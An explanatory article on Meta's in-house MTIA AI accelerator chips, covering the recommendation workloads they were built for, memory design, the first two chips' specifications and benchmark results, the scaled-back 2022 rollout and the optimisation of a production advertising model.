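# Meta's MTIA chips from 2023 to the March 2026 roadmap

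## What is MTIA, and what work was it built for?

The Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA) is a family of chips that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, designs for its own data centres. An accelerator is a processor that does the heavy arithmetic of AI models in place of a server's main processor, the CPU. Meta presented the first MTIA chip in May 2023 and the second in April 2024. Both run recommendation models, which score posts, videos and advertisements to decide what each user sees. On March 11, 2026, Meta announced four more chips. One trains recommendation models, and the other three mainly run generative AI models, which produce text and images.

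### A chip for one company

Most large AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and AMD sell to many customers. GPUs were first built to draw images, but they also suit AI because both jobs repeat simple arithmetic over large blocks of numbers. According to Meta's roadmap for its newest chips, *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026), GPU makers typically design for the most demanding job, large-scale training of generative models. Buyers then use the same chips for other work, often less cost-effectively.

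MTIA is an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) that Meta builds only for its own use. *Explaining MTIA* (Rijo, 2026) defines an ASIC as a processor for a narrow set of jobs. Designers who know which models a chip will run can leave out hardware that those models seldom use, and use the silicon, power and money elsewhere. The chip is still programmable, since each of its compute blocks combines small general-purpose cores with circuits for fixed tasks such as matrix multiplication. The risk is that the models change before the chip is ready, since Meta's roadmap puts the time from design to production at about two years in many cases.

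Recommendation was an obvious candidate for special hardware because it took up to 79% of the AI inference cycles (those spent running finished models to answer requests) in Facebook's data centres in 2019, according to *Understanding Capacity-Driven Scale-Out Neural Recommendation Inference* (2020). Models were also outgrowing CPUs, and *First-Generation Inference Accelerator Deployment at Facebook* (2021) gives response time as one reason the company added accelerators to its servers. Meta designed the first MTIA chip in 2020. When it announced the chip, Meta (2023) said that GPUs "were not always optimal" for its recommendation models at the efficiency it needed. In their conference slides, *Next Gen MTIA*, Maddury, Kansal and Wu (2024) distinguish between peak and effective performance. A chip with a high maximum rate of arithmetic can still run models slowly if its arithmetic units spend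 their time waiting for data.

*Meta's Second Generation AI Chip*, a paper by Coburn, Tang and colleagues for the 2025 ISCA computer architecture conference, gives the fullest account of the motives. Meta wanted a lower cost of ownership and protection against unpredictable GPU supplies. Maddury and colleagues linked the supply problem to generative AI, which was absorbing capacity. ServeTheHome's conference report, *Meta's MTIA Custom AI Silicon at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), explains part of the cost motive, describing in-house chips as a way to stop paying vendors' profit margins.

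Both arguments have limits. Meta still depends on outside firms for MTIA, since the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chips and the American chip company Broadcom helps develop them. Some of the GPUs' inefficiency also comes from software. In *Architecting for Hardware Diversity*, Zhang, Rahman and colleagues (2026) reworked Meta's recommendation models and low-level code for AMD GPUs, and raised training throughput by up to 1.5 times over a direct port from Nvidia hardware. Meta runs Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs and MTIA side by side, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to cost, resilience of supply and the freedom to match each model to suitable hardware.

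### Four kinds of AI work

Coburn and colleagues divide Meta's AI workloads into four categories: recommendation training, recommendation inference, generative AI training, and generative AI inference. Training uses past data to set a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A recommendation model returns a score, such as the probability that a user will click, while a generative model returns new text or images.

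The four categories place different demands on hardware. Recommendation inference happens while a user waits. For one of its five most important recommendation models, Meta requires that 99% of requests finish within 100 milliseconds. Such limits leave little time to collect requests into the large batches that big GPUs need for their best efficiency. No user waits during training, but many accelerators have to work in step. *MTIA 300* (Krishnamurthy and Bland, 2026) reports that communication between accelerators is the bottleneck in recommendation training, whereas large language models need enormous arithmetic throughput. In the decode stage of generative inference, when a language model produces its answer piece by piece, memory speed matters most.

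Meta optimised the first two MTIA chips only for recommendation inference. Coburn and colleagues reported in 2025 that this was still most of Meta's inference work.

### From a million candidates to a hundred

When a user opens Instagram, the app needs an advertisement to show. Meta has too many advertisements to run its best model on each one, so it narrows them down with a series of models, starting with those that need the least compute. Engineers call this series a funnel, and Meta uses a similar one for posts and videos.

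Retrieval comes first. A simple model processes millions of candidates and keeps between 10,000 and 100,000. Early-stage ranking cuts these to some hundreds with a somewhat larger model. Late-stage ranking then applies the most elaborate model to the few hundred that remain and puts the final results in order. Coburn and colleagues give these round figures for typical production models:

| Stage | Candidates | Model size | Operations per candidate |
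|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 1 million | 50–100 GB | 1–10 million |
| Early-stage ranking | 10,000 | 100–300 GB | 10–100 million |
| Late-stage ranking | 100 | 100–300 GB | 200 million–2 billion |

The last column of the original table is in "GFLOPS/sample" and ranges from 0.001 to 2. Here the unit means billions of arithmetic operations to score one sample, which is one candidate for one user, although FLOPS usually means operations per second.

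Multiplying the columns gives 1 to 10 trillion operations per request for retrieval, 0.1 to 1 trillion for early ranking, and 0.02 to 0.2 trillion for late ranking. The funnel exists because running the late-stage model on all million candidates would take 200 to 2,000 trillion operations, roughly 180 times as many as the three stages together. These are estimates from rounded figures, and the real counts vary. Rijo, for instance, describes advertising retrieval as starting from tens of millions of candidates.

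Besides doing arithmetic, a server running retrieval can spend much of its time preparing the input data and moving it between CPU and accelerator. In early ranking, the usual limit is how fast the chip can read its memory. Late-stage models differ by a factor of more than 60 in size and complexity, so a chip that suits one perfectly may suit another badly.

The newest recommendation models make this division harder to maintain. HSTU, a Meta design that borrows from the Transformer (the architecture behind language models), treats a user's past actions as a sequence. Coburn and colleagues list a 1 TB HSTU retrieval model that needs 10 billion operations per request and a 2 TB HSTU ranking model that needs 80 billion. These per-request counts are not directly comparable with the per-candidate column above. They put the increase in computation per request at 10 to 100 times over the most demanding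 earlier models.

### Embedding tables

Most of these gigabytes hold embedding tables. *Deep Learning Recommendation Model for Personalization and Recommendation Systems* (Naumov, Mudigere and colleagues, 2019) introduced Meta's main type of recommendation model, the deep learning recommendation model (DLRM). A DLRM takes in both quantities, such as a user's age, and categories, such as the ID of a post. The IDs are only labels, so post 5,001 is not "more" than post 5,000. An embedding table therefore gives each category a vector, a row of numbers that training adjusts until items that attract similar users have similar vectors.

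A DLRM then works in four steps:

1. It looks up the vector for each category. Where a feature has several values, such as the last twenty pages a user liked, it adds their vectors together, sometimes with weights.
2. A small neural network turns the quantities into one more vector of the same length.
3. The model multiplies every pair of vectors together, number by number, and sums each result (a dot product). This measures how well, say, this user and this advertisement match.
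4. A second neural network takes these results, along with the vector from step 2, and produces a probability, for example that the user will click.

One public data set that Naumov and colleagues describe has 13 quantities and 26 categories. The quantities together become one vector and each category becomes its own, which makes 27 vectors and 351 pairs. Comparing that many pairs takes a modest amount of arithmetic.

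A table with a row for each of 100 million posts, 128 numbers per row and two bytes per number takes up 25.6 GB of memory, and a model has many tables. Scoring one post reads only one 256-byte row from that table. The hardware therefore has to keep a lot of data readily accessible, but each request uses a small, scattered part of it and needs little arithmetic on that data.

Embeddings make up 90% of the size of the production models that Coburn and colleagues list. Krishnamurthy and Bland report that they can exceed 99% of a model's parameters. *Two-dimensional Sparse Parallelism for Large Scale Deep Learning Recommendation Model Training* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the embedding tables of industrial models typically contain trillions of parameters. At two bytes each, one trillion parameters fill 2 TB. Nvidia's B200, a current GPU, has 180 GB of memory, so holding the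 tables alone would take at least twelve B200s, however little arithmetic the model involved. This is why memory capacity was so important in the design of the early MTIA chips.

### Three kinds of memory

SRAM sits on the chip, next to the circuits that do the arithmetic. It is very fast but takes up a lot of silicon, so chips have little of it. The 2024 MTIA chip has 256 MB, a large amount for its size.

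LPDDR is low-power memory of the kind used in phones. It sits beside the chip on the circuit board and costs little per gigabyte. The 2024 chip can have up to 128 GB of LPDDR, about 500 times as much as its SRAM capacity, but reads it at one-thirteenth of the SRAM's speed.

HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, is made of stacked memory dies in the same package as the processor, which reads from them very quickly over thousands of short connections. The B200 reads its HBM at up to 8 TB per second, about forty times the LPDDR bandwidth of the 2024 chip. Memory type does not explain the whole difference, because the B200 is also a much larger chip that draws several times the power. HBM costs more than LPDDR and uses more power.

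For its first two chips, Meta combined a large SRAM with LPDDR instead of HBM. The LPDDR holds the big tables cheaply, and the SRAM holds the data that the model reuses often. In announcing the second chip, Meta (2024) said that the large SRAM also keeps the compute units busy when batches are small. Performance drops sharply once a model's working data no longer fits in SRAM, as Coburn and colleagues acknowledge. Meta switched to HBM with its 2026 chips.

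### Number formats and measures of cost

A chip's arithmetic speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. FP16 is a 16-bit floating-point format that can express both very small and fairly large values. INT8 stores whole numbers in 8 bits, which allows only 256 possible values. To use INT8, software divides the model's numbers by a scale factor and rounds them, a step called quantisation. If a layer's values run from −2 to 2 and the software maps them to −127 to 127, then 0.5 becomes 32, which converts back to about 0.504. INT8 numbers take half the memory of FP16 numbers, and MTIA's matrix circuits process them twice as fast, but the small rounding errors can make a model's predictions worse.

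Meta's published peak speeds for INT8 are therefore twice those for FP16, so comparisons between chips have to use the same format. FP16 is usually the relevant format for Meta's recommendation models. Coburn and colleagues found that using INT8 took considerable effort for each model and often sped up the whole model by only a few per cent.

Total cost of ownership (TCO) is the cost of buying hardware and running it over its working life, including electricity. Perf/TCO is the amount of work done per unit of that cost. A chip with a Perf/TCO of 1.5 relative to a GPU does 50% more work for the same money, or the same work for a third less. Performance per watt is the amount of work done per unit of power. A cheap chip may improve Perf/TCO without improving performance per watt if it uses just as much electricity per request. Coburn and colleagues observe that an in-house chip beats GPUs more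 easily on Perf/TCO than on performance per watt, because GPU makers have spent much longer on saving power. Their paper reports both measures as ratios to an unnamed GPU and gives no prices, so outsiders cannot recalculate the savings.

### The six chips

Meta renamed its first two chips when it published the 2026 roadmap. The 2023 chip, formerly MTIA v1 or MTIA 1, is now MTIA 100, and the 2024 chip, formerly MTIA v2 or MTIA 2i, is now MTIA 200. The intended work in the table is what Meta optimised each chip for, but the later chips can do more. Meta (2026) said that MTIA 400, 450 and 500 can run all its workloads, but it planned to use them mainly for generative AI inference into 2027.

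| Current name | Old name | Announced | Intended work | Main memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 100 | MTIA v1, MTIA 1 | May 18, 2023 | Recommendation inference | LPDDR |
| MTIA 200 | MTIA v2, MTIA 2i | April 10, 2024 | Recommendation inference | LPDDR |
| MTIA 300 | – | March 11, 2026 | Recommendation training | HBM |
| MTIA 400 | – | March 11, 2026 | Generative AI, also recommendation | HBM |
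| MTIA 450 | – | March 11, 2026 | Generative AI inference | HBM |
| MTIA 500 | – | March 11, 2026 | Generative AI inference | HBM |

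## What was the 2023 chip, and how far did it get?

Meta designed MTIA 100, its first in-house AI accelerator, in 2020 and presented it in May 2023. The chip only runs inference, despite the word "training" in the family's name.

Meta had already moved some of its inference from CPUs to Intel's NNP-I, a small inference chip, and then to GPUs when its models outgrew the NNP-I, according to the trade publication The Next Platform. Joel Coburn, a Meta software engineer, said at the launch that GPUs offered ample computing power and memory bandwidth but "were not designed with inference in mind". They remained inefficient on real models even after a lot of software work.

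### The chip and its server

TSMC makes MTIA 100 on its 7-nanometre process. The chip measures 373 square millimetres and runs at 800 MHz, a low clock speed that helps limit its power use. Meta's *MTIA v1* (2023) describes an eight-by-eight grid of 64 identical compute blocks, called processing elements (PEs). A network on the chip links the PEs to each other and to the memory. One job can use the whole grid, or several can each use part of it.

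The chip's peak speed is 102.4 trillion operations per second (TOPS) in INT8 and half that in FP16. With 64 PEs running at 800 MHz, the INT8 figure works out to about 1,000 multiplications and 1,000 additions per PE per cycle.

Supplying that much arithmetic with data is difficult. Coburn and colleagues give these figures for the chip's three levels of memory:

| Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
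| Local SRAM in each PE | 128 KB | 400 GB/s |
| SRAM shared by all PEs | 128 MB | 800 GB/s |
| LPDDR5 beside the chip | 32–64 GB | 176 GB/s |

At the launch, Meta stated a maximum of 128 GB of LPDDR5, but its later publications list no more than 64 GB.

The shared SRAM matters because it reduces the number of candidates MTIA 100 must score together to keep its arithmetic units busy. A neural network layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of parameters called weights. Each FP16 weight takes up two bytes, and scoring one candidate uses it for one multiplication and one addition, which is one operation per byte. MTIA 100 could do about 290 FP16 operations in the time it needs to read a byte from LPDDR5, so it would have to score about 290 candidates together if the weights were stored there. If the weights are in the shared SRAM, 64 candidates are enough. Real batches would need to be larger,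 because this calculation leaves out all other memory traffic.

Meta's launch post lists the chip's thermal design power, the heat its cooling system has to handle, as 25 watts. Coburn and colleagues later listed 35 watts, with 25 as the typical draw. Either figure is low enough for a small plug-in board, and Meta put twelve of these boards in each server. Switches connect the boards to the server's CPU and to one another, so the boards can exchange data without involving the CPU. The server also has 96 GB of ordinary memory, which can hold more embedding tables.

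The whole server draws 780 watts, about 300 of which go to the twelve chips. The Next Platform calculated a peak of 1.58 INT8 TOPS per watt for the server, and 1.57 for Nvidia's DGX H100, a server with eight of Nvidia's best GPUs at the time. Joshi, in *Meta AI Chip Targeted Recommenders*, gives 4 TOPS per watt for the chip alone.

### Inside a processing element

Each PE has two general-purpose cores and several fixed-function units, which are circuits that each do one kind of task. Together, these units do most of the heavy computation. Both cores use RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions a processor carries out. One core also has vector instructions, which apply the same operation to many numbers at once. Patel and Wong (2023), in *Meta Custom Silicon*, reported that Meta licensed the cores from Andes, a company that designs processor cores for other firms' chips.

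In slides on programming the chip, Levenstein, Iwasaki and Cherniavskii, in *Triton for MTIA*, outline a typical program: load data into the PE, compute, and write the result back. Coburn and colleagues describe the individual units as they appear in the 2024 chip, which kept the same basic design. One layer of a neural network passes through a PE as follows:

1. The RISC-V cores run the program and send commands to the command processor, a circuit that schedules the other units.
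2. The fabric interface copies inputs and weights from LPDDR5 or shared SRAM into the PE's local memory.
3. If necessary, the memory layout unit rearranges the data, for example by swapping the rows and columns of a matrix.
4. The dot product engine does the multiplications. It keeps one block of numbers in its own cache while a second block streams in from local memory.
5. The reduction engine adds up the products. It can also send partial sums to the neighbouring PE.
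6. The SIMD engine applies the layer's nonlinear function, often by looking up an approximate value in a small table.
7. The fabric interface writes the result back to shared SRAM or LPDDR5.

These steps overlap. The local memory holds data in circular buffers, which the program refills from the beginning when it reaches the end. The command processor tracks which data has arrived and starts each unit as soon as its input is ready. The fabric interface can therefore fetch the next block while the dot product engine works on the current one.

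Most layers are too big for one PE. For example, the weights of a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs take up 2 MB in FP16, sixteen times the local memory of a PE. Splitting them into 64 blocks of 128 by 128 weights, one per PE, reduces this to 32 KB in each. The eight PEs in a column of the grid need the same 128 inputs, which the chip can broadcast to them. The eight PEs in a row each produce a partial sum for the same 128 outputs, and the reduction engines combine these sums by passing them from neighbour to neighbour.

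The chip's speed depends heavily on software that uses these shortcuts. Levenstein and his co-authors tested a prototype compiler for Triton, a language for writing GPU programs. The compiler did not yet support broadcasts or reductions between PEs. Its code ran about as fast as Meta's existing code for minor operations, but slower for layers like the one above.

### Results on five recommendation models

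Meta compared MTIA 100 with an NNP-I and an unnamed GPU on five DLRMs, two of low complexity, two of medium complexity and one of high complexity. It measured how many trillion operations per second each chip achieved per watt (TFLOPS/W) while running the complete model. Meta reported that MTIA 100 was the most efficient of the three on all four simpler models. On the high-complexity model it achieved less than half the GPU's efficiency. The results for that model and the second medium-complexity model were:

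| TFLOPS per watt | NNP-I | MTIA 100 | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium complexity 2 | 0.040 | 0.063 | 0.052 |
| High complexity | 0.012 | 0.061 | 0.129 |

The results convert to about 16 joules per trillion operations for MTIA 100 on both models. The GPU used 19 joules on the medium-complexity model but only 8 on the high-complexity one.

Meta attributed this to MTIA 100 performing better with small matrices and small batches, which dominate in simple models. Complex models use larger matrices, and GPU software was much better optimised for these, though Meta expected its own software to become similarly efficient over time. Roman Levenstein, an engineering director at Meta, said at the launch that the models spent most of their time on fully connected layers, the kind of matrix multiplication described above. On these layers alone, MTIA 100 achieved up to twice the GPU's performance per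 watt.

The chip might not have saved energy overall, even though it beat the GPU on four models out of five. If Meta ran only the two models in the table, the GPU would use less total energy once the complex model made up more than about 28% of the arithmetic. Meta did not break down its real workload in its launch post, but its recommendation models were becoming more complex, which favoured the GPU.

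The results are also far below the chip's peak. At 25 watts, MTIA 100 could in theory deliver about 2 TFLOPS per watt in FP16, so it achieved roughly 3% of its maximum. If Meta instead counted a twelfth of the server's 780 watts for each chip, the share rises to 8%. Meta did not specify in the post which power figure it used. Some shortfall is normal for recommendation models, since looking up embeddings takes time but little arithmetic. Meta also found that networking and communication took up a significant part of its workloads' running time, and concluded that later chips needed a better balance between computing power, memory bandwidth and the links between chips.

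The choice of GPU matters too. Patel and Wong were told that it was apparently from Nvidia's older Ampere generation, which they considered reasonable because MTIA 100 was itself an old chip by 2023. They concluded that MTIA 100 would lose to Nvidia's newer GPUs on performance per watt in most workloads, but they estimated this from the newer GPUs' extra performance, without running a new test. Joshi called Meta's results "mediocre".

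### The cancelled rollout

In April 2023, a few weeks before the launch, Reuters' *Inside Meta's scramble to catch up on AI* reported that Meta had given up on a large-scale rollout of an in-house inference chip. Reuters spoke to 12 people, all unnamed. Two said Meta had started using the chip alongside its CPUs, but that by 2021 this combination was slower and less efficient than GPUs, which could also run a wider range of models. One source said executives cancelled the rollout planned for 2022 and instead ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs that year. Meta declined to comment on the chip's performance, the order, or whether it had abandoned the chip.

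The switch to GPUs cost Meta more than the price of the chips. GPUs draw more power than CPUs and have to be placed close together, with fast connections between them. According to an internal memo and four sources, the data centres needed liquid cooling and 24 to 32 times as much networking capacity. Reuters reported that the overhaul of Meta's AI infrastructure added about $4 billion a quarter to its capital spending.

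The April article did not name the chip, but it was very probably MTIA 100. Joshi says outright that they are the same chip. Paul and Nellis, who covered the launch for Reuters, connected MTIA 100 with the agency's earlier report that Meta would not deploy its first in-house AI chip widely. Levenstein and his co-authors call MTIA Meta's first in-house machine learning accelerator, which makes an earlier one unlikely. The dates mostly fit as well. Patel and Wong read the markings on the chips in Meta's launch video and found that they were packaged in the last full week of August 2021, in time for a rollout in 2022. The claim that the chip had already disappointed by 2021 fits less well, because if the chips in the video were among the first, Meta had only a few months of that year to evaluate them.

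Meta's test results are consistent with the Reuters account. A chip can use less energy than a GPU on simple models and still be the worse choice for a company whose models are growing and changing quickly. In Meta's own tests, MTIA 100 was well behind on the most complex model, even with software from 2023.

It is less clear how many of the chips Meta used. Reuters' two sources said the company had made some use of the chip. Dataconomy, a technology news site, describes an inference chip that Meta scrapped after poor results in small-scale testing, followed by an MTIA chip that it deployed for Facebook and Instagram. That account makes sense if the scrapped chip was MTIA 100 and the deployed one was MTIA 200. Coburn and colleagues, writing for Meta in 2025, call MTIA 100 "experimental" and describe only its successor as "deployed at scale".

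Meta's other statements are more ambiguous. In April 2024, it wrote that MTIA was deployed and "serving models in production", which could refer to either generation or both. The "hundreds of thousands" of chips that Meta counted in March 2026 cover the whole MTIA family. Neither statement shows that MTIA 100 was widely used. The evidence best supports a limited deployment, and Meta has not published its size.

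Joshi called the chip "defunct" in 2023, but much of the software written for it survived. Patel and Wong saw the first generation largely as a way to develop that software, including support for PyTorch, the programming framework Meta's engineers use to write their models. Meta made MTIA 200 compatible with code for MTIA 100, and reported that this allowed the new chip to handle live traffic within days.

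Reuters' sources also described a successor that would both train and run models, which Meta planned to finish around 2025. The first training chip Meta announced was MTIA 300.

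## How did the 2024 chip make recommendation cheaper?

Meta reports that MTIA 200 does the same recommendation work as GPUs for 44% less money on average. It uses about as much power as GPUs for that work, so almost all of the saving comes from cheaper hardware. The chip is small, its main memory is inexpensive LPDDR5, and each server holds 24 chips. That memory is also slow, so Meta's engineers had to do a lot of software work to keep most of a model's data out of it.

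### Specifications

Coburn and colleagues give these figures for the two generations:

| | MTIA 100 | MTIA 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | TSMC 7 nm | TSMC 5 nm |
| Clock speed | 800 MHz | 1.35 GHz |
| Peak speed, INT8 | 102.4 TOPS | 354 TOPS |
| Peak speed, FP16 | 51.2 TFLOPS | 177 TFLOPS |
| Local SRAM in each PE | 128 KB at 0.4 TB/s | 384 KB at 1 TB/s |
| Shared SRAM | 128 MB at 0.8 TB/s | 256 MB at 2.7 TB/s |
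| LPDDR5 | 32–64 GB at 176 GB/s | 64–128 GB at 204.8 GB/s |
| Link to the server's CPU | 16 GB/s | 32 GB/s |
| Thermal design power | 35 W (25 W typical) | 85 W (65 W typical) |

Meta gave the chip's power as 90 watts in its April 2024 announcement, and Maddury and colleagues used the same figure in their slides later that year. The 2025 paper gives a lower figure and does not explain why.

MTIA 200 kept the grid of 64 PEs, and the die grew by only 13%, to 421 square millimetres. Peak speed rose to about 3.5 times that of MTIA 100 because the clock runs 1.7 times as fast and each PE does twice as many multiplications per cycle. In early tests on four models, Meta measured three times the old chip's performance. The new server, with twice as many chips and a more powerful pair of CPUs, handled six times as much work as its predecessor and 1.5 times as much per watt, so it draws about four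 times as much power.

### Keeping data out of the slow memory

From MTIA 100 to MTIA 200, arithmetic speed and SRAM bandwidth both more than tripled, but LPDDR5 bandwidth rose by only 16%. (Coburn and colleagues give this increase as about 1.4 times, which does not match their own specifications.) MTIA 200 can do about 860 FP16 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from LPDDR5, compared with 290 for MTIA 100. A layer with its weights in LPDDR5 would therefore have to score about 860 candidates together to keep the arithmetic units busy. If the weights are in the shared SRAM, 66 candidates are enough, almost the same as on MTIA 100.

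The SRAM is 13 times faster than the LPDDR5, so performance depends on how often the chip finds its data in SRAM. If both memories supply data at the same time, the chip can run at the SRAM's full speed only when at least 92% of the data comes from SRAM. At 80%, the LPDDR5 limits total bandwidth to about 1 TB per second, and at 50%, to about 0.4 TB per second.

Coburn and colleagues report that SRAM serves more than 95% of memory accesses by the dense layers, which do the matrix multiplications, and 40 to 60% of those by embedding lookups. They found the second figure surprisingly high, since the lookups are scattered over tables hundreds of times larger than the SRAM. The cache can serve this many because, as Zhang and colleagues note, models read some rows more often than others, and a cache can hold the popular ones. Lookups also take up a smaller share of the running time as models grow,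 so the remaining misses matter less.

Software configures the 256 MB of shared SRAM in blocks of 32 MB. Each block can be scratch memory, which keeps data until the software removes it, or a cache, which automatically discards data to make room for more. Meta's tuning software reserves enough scratch memory for the model's activations, the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next, and leaves the rest as a cache, mainly for weights.

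Activations benefit more from the reserved space because one layer's results can overwrite another's once the model has finished with them. Weights do not change during inference, so the cache can drop them and read them again later, but it has to write activations to LPDDR5 before dropping them.

This makes batch size a compromise. A larger batch uses each weight more often, but it also produces more activations, which may no longer fit in SRAM. For each model, Meta's software builds versions with several batch sizes and replays recorded traffic to find the fastest. It also adjusts how long a server waits to combine incoming requests into one batch.

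Some layers have too many weights for this to be enough. Coburn and colleagues describe one with a batch size of 512 and a 26,592 by 2,048 weight matrix, which takes up 109 MB in FP16. Reading the weights from LPDDR5 takes at least 0.53 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 0.32 milliseconds at peak speed. The arithmetic units would be idle about 40% of the time even in the best case.

A larger batch risked overflowing the SRAM, so the engineers tried to use all the available LPDDR5 bandwidth instead. Their new code first loads the activations into the PEs' local memory. It then broadcasts each block of weights to a whole column of PEs, and fetches later blocks into the shared SRAM before the PEs need them. This improved latency by 45% and used more than 95% of the LPDDR5 bandwidth.

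Fusion was the most effective way to shrink the activations. It combines several operations into one program so that their intermediate results stay in the PEs' local memory. One fusion made some models up to 15% faster. Zhang and colleagues report that removing duplicated data from certain matrix multiplications cut activation memory by about 25% and allowed embedding tables 10 to 50 times as large.

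Unlike Meta, the chip companies Cerebras and Groq use only SRAM, with no external memory. That would not work for Meta's embedding tables, because the 24 chips in a server have only about 6 GB of shared SRAM in total, while LPDDR5 gives the server up to 3 TB.

### Why 24 small chips can match eight GPUs

According to Coburn and colleagues, a server with 24 MTIA 200 chips performs about as well as Meta's server with eight GPUs, so each chip replaces about a third of a GPU. Together, the 24 chips can perform at most 4.2 quadrillion FP16 operations per second, slightly less than two of Nvidia's B200s. The GPUs in the comparison therefore either were much slower than a B200 or ran far below their peak speed on Meta's models.

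Each server has two CPUs, and each CPU connects through a switch to six boards, each with two MTIA chips. Meta uses the same open-source server design, Grand Teton, for its GPUs, which reduces development costs. Putting 24 chips in one server also spreads the cost of the CPUs, ordinary memory and network cards over more accelerators.

Small chips waste less capacity when models differ in size. Some of Meta's recommendation models need 10 million operations per candidate and a few gigabytes of memory, while others need more than a billion operations and up to 100 GB. If a model needed the capacity of 1.2 GPUs, Meta would have to reserve two and leave 40% of their capacity idle. With chips a third as powerful as a GPU, the same model would need 3.6 chips, so Meta could reserve four and leave only 10% idle.

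Changes in traffic increase the waste, because Meta must keep spare capacity for the busiest times. Coburn and colleagues found that MTIA 200's advantage over GPUs, in both Perf/TCO and performance per watt, was 5 to 90% larger in production than in tests with recorded traffic. They attribute part of the difference to variable load, which leaves large devices underused.

The dense packing also has disadvantages. Each chip's share of the CPU's memory bandwidth is only 38 GB per second, which becomes the bottleneck when all 24 chips run simple models at once. Meta's engineers reduced the problem by removing unnecessary copies of the input data and converting 32-bit numbers to 16 bits, which halved the data to transfer. A model too large for one chip's memory has to be split across several chips, which makes it harder to schedule.

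### Results on nine production models

Coburn and colleagues compared MTIA 200 with a GPU on nine models that Meta uses in production. They called five of them low complexity (LC) and four high complexity (HC). A value above 1 means that MTIA 200 did better:

| Model | Million operations per candidate | Perf/TCO relative to GPU | Performance per watt relative to GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC1 | 15 | 2.02 | 1.21 |
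| LC2 | 50 | 1.52 | 0.91 |
| LC3 | 57 | 1.53 | 0.90 |
| LC4 | 91 | 1.68 | 1.01 |
| LC5 | 105 | 2.10 | 1.20 |
| HC1 | 480 | 1.80 | 1.06 |
| HC2 | 600 | 1.33 | 0.80 |
| HC3 | 940 | 1.70 | 1.02 |
| HC4 | 1,000 | 1.38 | 0.83 |

The average Perf/TCO is 1.67, so the same work costs about 40% less. The saving ranges from 25% for HC2 to 52% for LC5. Meta reports an average saving of 44%, which corresponds to a Perf/TCO of about 1.79. That figure covers the models Meta had launched on the chip, so it may include models outside the 1.67 average or weight some models more heavily.

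MTIA 200 did somewhat better on the simpler models, with an average Perf/TCO of 1.77 compared with 1.55 for the complex ones, but complexity explains only part of the variation. LC1 is more efficient than LC2 because its batch size is about 4,000 rather than 512. HC1 needs unusually little memory for its complexity and can use batches of about 2,000. Meta also spent more time optimising HC1 than HC2 or HC4, because HC1 brings in much more revenue. HC2 requires more work from the server's CPUs, which lowers its efficiency.

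MTIA 200's performance per watt averages 0.99 times that of the GPUs, so it saved practically no energy. For every model, the Perf/TCO ratio is 1.66 to 1.75 times the performance-per-watt ratio. By Meta's accounting, then, the GPUs cost about 1.7 times as much to own per watt as MTIA 200, and this difference accounts for almost all of the average saving. Zhang and colleagues, comparing AMD and Nvidia GPUs, explain that power is only a small part of Meta's TCO and that buying the hardware is the main cost.

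Meta took the measurements itself and has not disclosed the GPU's name or price. Coburn and colleagues do not break down TCO either, so it is unclear whether it includes the cost of designing the chip and adapting models to it. Because those costs are largely fixed, the real saving would depend on how many chips Meta uses. ServeTheHome's report from the Hot Chips conference, *Meta AI Acceleration in the Next-Gen Meta MTIA for Recommendation Inference* (2024), had already noted that Meta's performance results were hard to judge without knowing the baseline.

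The evidence that the chip does the job as well as a GPU is stronger. Meta ran the same trained models on both kinds of hardware in the same data centre regions, split live user traffic between them, and compared advertising revenue, response times, error rates and prediction accuracy. Coburn and colleagues report that MTIA 200 met its response-time targets and that the models' quality was comparable.

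### Porting an advertising model

HC3 is one of Meta's five most important recommendation models and produces a significant share of its advertising revenue. When Meta first tested it on MTIA 200, its Perf/TCO was only 50% of the GPU's, so the same work would have cost twice as much. Eight months later, when the model went into production, Perf/TCO had reached 180% and performance per watt was 2% better than the GPU's. (The chart of the nine models gives 1.7 instead of 1.8, without explanation.)

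Other engineers kept working on the model's predictions during those eight months, so it grew from 140 million to 940 million operations per candidate and gained attention layers like those in language models. Its embedding tables take up tens of gigabytes, and Meta splits the model across two chips. One part, the remote network, looks up the embeddings. The other, the merge network, combines them with the remaining data and calculates the score.

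The engineers first optimised individual operations. They fused several parallel layers that needed the same rearranged input, which shrank the activations and raised the cache hit rate. They also combined hundreds of small normalisation layers, which keep a network's numbers in a stable range, so that the chip had fewer jobs to start. In the attention layers, one custom operation replaced a series of steps that cut up and rearranged data. Choosing the best code for each layer's shape halved the merge network's running time.

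They also influenced the model's design. One proposed change would have tripled the embedding data entering the merge network. Throughput fell by 90% in tests, because the activations no longer fit in SRAM and the chip had to fetch them from LPDDR5. The engineers rejected this version and added two more layers to the merge network instead. These improved the predictions by a similar amount, and their activations were small enough to stay in SRAM.

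Copying user data at a later stage of the model also raised throughput by 17%. Each request concerns one user and many advertisements, so the model has to copy the user's data once for every advertisement. After a change to the model, the early layers of the merge network needed only the user's data, so the copying could happen after those layers, and they no longer processed identical copies.

The last problem was the order of jobs. Ideally, a chip finishes the lookups and the merge network for one request before it starts the next, but it sometimes ran a second request's lookups first, which delayed the first request's merge job. 99% of requests finished within 99 milliseconds. The limit for that figure was 100, so Meta could not send the chip more work even though it was often idle. The engineers combined two kinds of lookup, with and without weights, into one job. This halved the number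 of lookup jobs and lowered the figure to 86 milliseconds, which left room for more traffic.

The port shows that much of MTIA 200's cost advantage came from engineering work after the chip was finished. HC3 earns enough to justify eight months of effort, but many of Meta's models do not. It is unclear how much Meta improved the GPU version over the same period. Some of the changes, such as copying the user data later, could plausibly help a GPU too.

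### Writing code for the chip

Meta uses automatic tuning for models that are not worth so much manual work. For each model, its software chooses the batch size, the number of chips and how to divide the SRAM. It also chooses among many versions of the code for each matrix multiplication. Testing them all took too long, so Meta built a database of earlier results, and the software picks the version that worked best for matrices of similar shapes. This made the search up to 1,000 times faster, and the chosen code performs within 5% of the best version.

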